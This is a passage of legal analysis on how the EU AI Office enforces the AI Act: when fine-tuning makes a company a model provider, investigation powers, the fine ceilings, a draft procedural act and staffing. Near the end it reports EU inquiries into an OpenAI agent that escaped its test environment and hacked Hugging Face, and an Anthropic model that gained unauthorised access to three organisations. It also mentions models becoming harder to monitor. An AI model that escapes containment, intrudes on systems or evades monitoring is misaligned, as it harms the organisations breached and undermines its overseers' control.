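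The hiring-tool cases will matter more once the high-risk duties apply. The amending regulation postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Until those dates, the authorities can enforce the bans and transparency duties against these systems, but not the main requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight.

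### When adapting a model makes a company its provider

The start-up in the table licenses its model, but many companies fine-tune the models they license, which means training them further on their own data. A start-up that changes a model enough can become the provider of a new general-purpose model. Its hiring tool would then run on its own model, and supervision would pass from the national authority to the AI Office.

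The Commission addressed this boundary in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. A company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider if the modification takes more than one third of the computing power used to train the original, measured in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs.

If the original model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the threshold is 10²⁴. A start-up that fine-tunes the model on past job applications might use 6 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.2% of the original amount, so it stays well below the threshold and under national supervision. A large company that retrains the model with 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 40% of the original amount, exceeds the threshold and becomes a provider.

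Developers often keep their training figures secret, so the guidelines contain a fallback for companies that cannot find out or estimate the original amount. The threshold is then one third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and one third of 10²³ if it does not. This can produce strange results. If the model in the example did not pose systemic risk, a company that used 5 × 10²² operations and knew the original figure would be far below the threshold, at less than 2%. If the company could not find out or estimate that figure, the threshold would fall to about 3.3 × 10²², and the same work would make it a provider.

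The Commission wrote this test before it proposed exclusive competence, to decide who must comply with the duties for model providers. The test is only indicative. Computing power is a rough measure of how much a model has changed, because a small amount of well-chosen training can remove a model's safety behaviour, while a large amount may add little more than another language. It is also debatable whether a company that has heavily modified someone else's model has "developed" it in the sense of Article 75.

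The data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to specify which models would trigger exclusive competence, but the final article does not specify them. Most start-ups doing ordinary fine-tuning can safely assume they remain under national supervision. But a company near the threshold may need to know how another company trained its model before it can tell which authority supervises it.

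## The AI Office's powers and their first months in use

Articles 75a to 75d of the AI Act give the AI Office powers to investigate the companies behind the systems it supervises and to punish breaches. The Commission had wanted to define these powers later, in an implementing act, but the European Union wrote them into the law itself. They have applied since 2 August 2026, the same day the AI Office's exclusive competence began, which avoided a period in which nobody could fine these companies.

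Suppose a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion sells a companion chatbot built on its own model. The company's European headquarters are in Ireland. Parents in Portugal believe the chatbot manipulates lonely teenagers into spending large sums, which could breach the Act's ban on harmful manipulation.

### How a case starts

The parents can complain to the AI Office, but the new articles set no deadline for dealing with complaints. They may do better to go to the Portuguese market surveillance authority. If that authority has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach, it can ask the AI Office to assess the matter. Its request must name the company, describe the facts and identify the rules the company may have broken. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request. Within four months, it must announce that it will use its powers or give reasons for not doing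 so.

This partly answers the data protection authorities' worry about what happens if the AI Office does nothing. Having to give reasons makes it harder for the AI Office to drop a serious case quietly. But if it declines, the Portuguese authority still cannot take over the case. Four months is also a long time if the chatbot stays on sale, and there is no shorter deadline for urgent cases.

Article 75a also allows a national authority to send a request when it has only "reason to suspect" a breach. No deadline applies to these requests, so an authority with good evidence should use the stricter procedure.

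A company's own report can also start a case. Providers of high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises must report serious incidents to the Office, which then informs the authority in the provider's home country. If a hiring tool from an Irish provider caused a serious incident in Portugal, the Office would have to inform the Irish authority, but the paragraph does not mention the Portuguese one. The companion chatbot is probably not high-risk, so the parents could not count on such a report.

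### Gathering evidence

The AI Office can begin with a "simple request" for information. The company does not have to answer, but it risks a fine for an incorrect or misleading answer. If the AI Office asks by formal decision, the company must answer, though it can challenge the decision at the Court of Justice.

It is unclear whether the AI Office can fine a company for an incomplete answer to a simple request. Article 75a refers only to incorrect or misleading answers to such requests, while Article 75c also covers incomplete answers and applies to requests in general. Since a company may refuse to answer a simple request, punishing it for honestly answering half the questions would make little sense.

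The AI Office can use these powers before it formally opens an investigation. To open one, it needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach and must notify the company. It can order the company to preserve data, provide access to the chatbot and explain how it works. The AI Office can also obtain samples under a cover identity, so its staff could presumably pose as a lonely teenager to see how the chatbot responds.

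Officials may use this evidence only under the AI Act, but that includes the Act's rules on models. If the chatbot's records suggested that the model's training caused the problem, the AI Office could apparently use them in a case about the model too.

The AI Office can also inspect a company remotely or on site. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, calling in the police where appropriate. But officials can enter only premises in the EU. If a company's engineers built a chatbot in California, officials may find little at its Dublin office, so remote inspections and orders to provide access will often matter more.

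If Irish law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the AI Office must apply for it. The judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and can ask why the AI Office suspects a breach and how serious it is. The judge cannot decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand information from the AI Office's case file. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the AI Office's decision.

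EU competition law limits national judges in much the same way. The limits prevent courts in 27 countries from applying different standards, but as a result a judge must rely largely on the AI Office's account of the evidence.

The law includes a small concession to governments that did not want AI Office inspectors in their public bodies. If an investigation involves access to a public authority's data or AI system, the national market surveillance authority must assist the AI Office. The national authority can therefore follow what the inspectors do, but it has no veto.

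The AI Office cannot avoid these conditions by using the general powers in the 2019 market surveillance regulation. According to recital 33, any limits the new articles place on a type of power still apply.

### From preliminary findings to a decision

If the evidence supports the parents, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings before it decides that the company broke the rules. It must also explain which measures it is considering. The company can respond and has a right to see the AI Office's file, on terms that the two sides negotiate or, if they cannot agree, that the AI Office sets. This right does not cover internal documents or the AI Office's correspondence with national authorities, so the company would not see what the Portuguese authority had written.

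The company can try to end the case by offering commitments, such as age checks and a limit on spending. If the AI Office thinks these commitments would solve the problem, it can make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, or if the company breaks its commitments or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

Commitments can protect users sooner than long legal proceedings can. But they leave open whether the company broke the law, so other companies learn little about what counts as banned manipulation. This is a significant drawback while there are hardly any decisions to learn from.

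If the AI Office does not accept commitments and finds a breach, it adopts a non-compliance decision. It can order the company to fix the chatbot within a reasonable period, impose a fine, or restrict or withdraw the chatbot. The AI Office must notify the authorities in the affected countries before restricting or withdrawing the chatbot, but it does not need their consent. If it finds no grounds for a non-compliance decision, it must formally close the case.

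The AI Office must publish its decisions on commitments and non-compliance, including the names of the parties and any penalties. A company can challenge a fine at the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. This full review is important because the AI Office investigates the case, decides it and sets the fine.

### What the penalties could amount to

The AI Office's fines have the same Article 99 ceilings as national ones. At a turnover of €100 billion, the percentage always exceeds the fixed amount and so sets the maximum:

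| Breach | Ceiling | Maximum for this company |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €35 million or 7% | €7 billion |
| Other breach, including of an order or binding commitment | €15 million or 3% | €3 billion |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | €1 billion |

The company could therefore face a fine of up to €7 billion if the chatbot used banned manipulation, or up to €3 billion if it only failed to tell users that they were talking to an AI. When setting the fine, the AI Office must consider factors such as how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

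The AI Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a company cooperate with an investigation or obey a decision. A company with an annual turnover of €100 billion makes about €274 million a day, so it would pay up to €13.7 million for each day of delay. The payments could reach about €411 million after 30 days and €3 billion after 219 days. The law's wording could also mean 5% of *annual* turnover for each day, but that would be €5 billion a day, which lawmakers cannot have intended.

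These rules make clear that the AI Office can fine the provider of an AI system, which was previously in doubt. They also create an imbalance, because the maximum fine for breaching the rules on general-purpose models is still 3%. If a company's chatbot harms users, the AI Office can impose a much larger fine for a banned practice in the product than for failing to manage the model's risks.

### Which duties the AI Office can enforce now

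The AI Office has these powers already, but not all of the duties it will enforce apply yet:

| Duties | AI Office can enforce them from |
|---|---|
| Original bans, such as harmful manipulation | 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
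| High-risk duties for Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explained that the transparency rules require certain systems to tell users they are dealing with AI and to mark generated content, for example with watermarks or metadata.

The new bans are likely to test the AI Office's technical skills. A provider breaks them if it sells a system intended to produce the banned material. It can also break them with an ordinary image generator that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical changes. The AI Office will have to judge whether filters and refusal training work well enough, including against users who try to get around them, and knowing the underlying model should help it do so.

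The high-risk duties will not have their full effect as soon as they start to apply. If a provider launches a hiring tool before 2 December 2027, the duties apply to it only if the provider significantly changes its design after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not significantly changed.

The final law differs from the 2025 proposal for the few systems that need an outside assessment before they go on sale. The AI Office is responsible for assessing the systems it supervises, but the Commission must assign the work to approved testing bodies, known as notified bodies, which the provider pays directly. This arrangement makes the Commission less likely to have to contradict its own assessment later, although the testing bodies still act on its behalf.

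### The October 2026 draft on procedure

Articles 75c and 75d leave some procedural details to an implementing act. On 12 October 2026, the Commission published a draft of that act, which covers access to the file, the protection of business secrets, and the time limits for imposing and collecting fines (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

Under the law, the AI Office has five years from the end of a continuing breach to impose a fine. Under the draft, any of six investigative steps would restart this period, up to a total of ten years. If the chatbot company stopped manipulating users on 1 March 2027, the AI Office would have until 1 March 2032 to fine it. Taking one of the six steps on 1 March 2030 would move the deadline to 1 March 2035. A further step in 2034 could extend it only to 1 March 2037, assuming the ten years also run from the end of the breach.

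The draft would also give companies access to the file only through outside advisers. This protects the secrets of competitors and others who supply evidence. But the chatbot company's engineers might be best able to spot a mistake in a technical analysis, and they would have to rely on advisers who know the system less well.

The Commission accepted comments until 9 November. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, broadly supported the draft. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) also recommended stronger protection for third parties who provide information, and equal treatment of the parties on time limits. Stronger protection for these third parties matters in cases like the Portuguese one, because a former employee may know more than the parents about why the chatbot behaves as it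 does.

The Commission planned to adopt the rules in the last quarter of 2026, but by early December there was no sign that it had. The AI Office can open cases without the rules, since the law already contains the right of access and the five-year limits.

The Commission's separate procedural rules for cases about general-purpose models took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

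### Enforcement so far

There was also no public sign of an investigation under Article 75a by early December 2026. The AI Office may still have opened one, because it must notify the company but does not have to tell the public. It would not be surprising if it had opened none, since the new bans had applied for only a few days and it would have had until 2 December to answer a national request received on 2 August.

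News reports about EU investigations of the American AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic concern the rules on general-purpose models, not AI systems. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August. It can send such requests under Article 91, which is separate from its powers over AI systems.

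In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office requested information because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

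*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked for more details on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, noted that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents at all. They disagree because the Act generally exempts testing before release. The AI Office could not avoid this exemption by treating the agents as AI systems under Article 75, because it covers systems as well as models.

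*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, by the European Commission, describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice for models, with formal powers available if the dialogues are not enough. For AI systems, Article 75c allows a "structured dialogue" before the AI Office orders measures against a provider. If the AI Office relies on these talks as heavily for systems as it does for models, it may settle many problems without publishing a decision.

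The Commission has also designated ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, as a very large online search engine. This gives the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act a role alongside the AI Office. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface recommended that the two teams connect their risk assessments. That would be sensible, but the teams will have to respect the limits on sharing evidence between the two laws.

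National authorities are involved in the preparations. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in September the AI Board discussed cooperation on market surveillance and pre-sale assessments.

### Staff and resources

Much of the criticism has focused on the AI Office's small staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. By late September, the New York Times put the AI safety unit at about 40 people, according to Uuk. Eight think tanks called for 160 staff by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from the Czech site AI Founders.

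These figures cover a team that works on models, so they are hard to compare with the 53 posts that the Commission estimated in 2025 for its new tasks. They do not show how many people supervise chatbots, hiring tools and platform systems under Article 75. Nair reported on the news site Forkast that the AI Office was also recruiting about 40 contract staff, including technologists and lawyers, with applications due by 8 September. It is unclear how many of them would work on AI systems.

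Politicians have also complained about the pace. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing field. In November, The Future Society and other organisations urged EU leaders to follow up the requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check companies' claims itself. Both criticisms mainly concern advanced models, but a shortage of technical experts would slow cases about AI systems too.

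The Commission has not directly said whether the AI Office has enough staff. Its closest answer is that the Office has "established the structures and competencies needed" to use its powers over models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has also promised to take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules.

Under the new Article 64(3), the AI Office must receive adequate resources to enforce the Act. But the article sets no minimum number of staff and leaves funding to the normal EU budget process, so a breach would be difficult to prove. The AI Office can charge companies that break the rules for the full cost of its work on their cases, but this does not help it hire people before a case begins. Fines go to the general EU budget.

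Recital 29 calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Most of the posts in the 2025 estimate were not permanent, and the September recruitment was also for contract staff. Some of these staff may leave before a long investigation ends and take their knowledge of the case with them.
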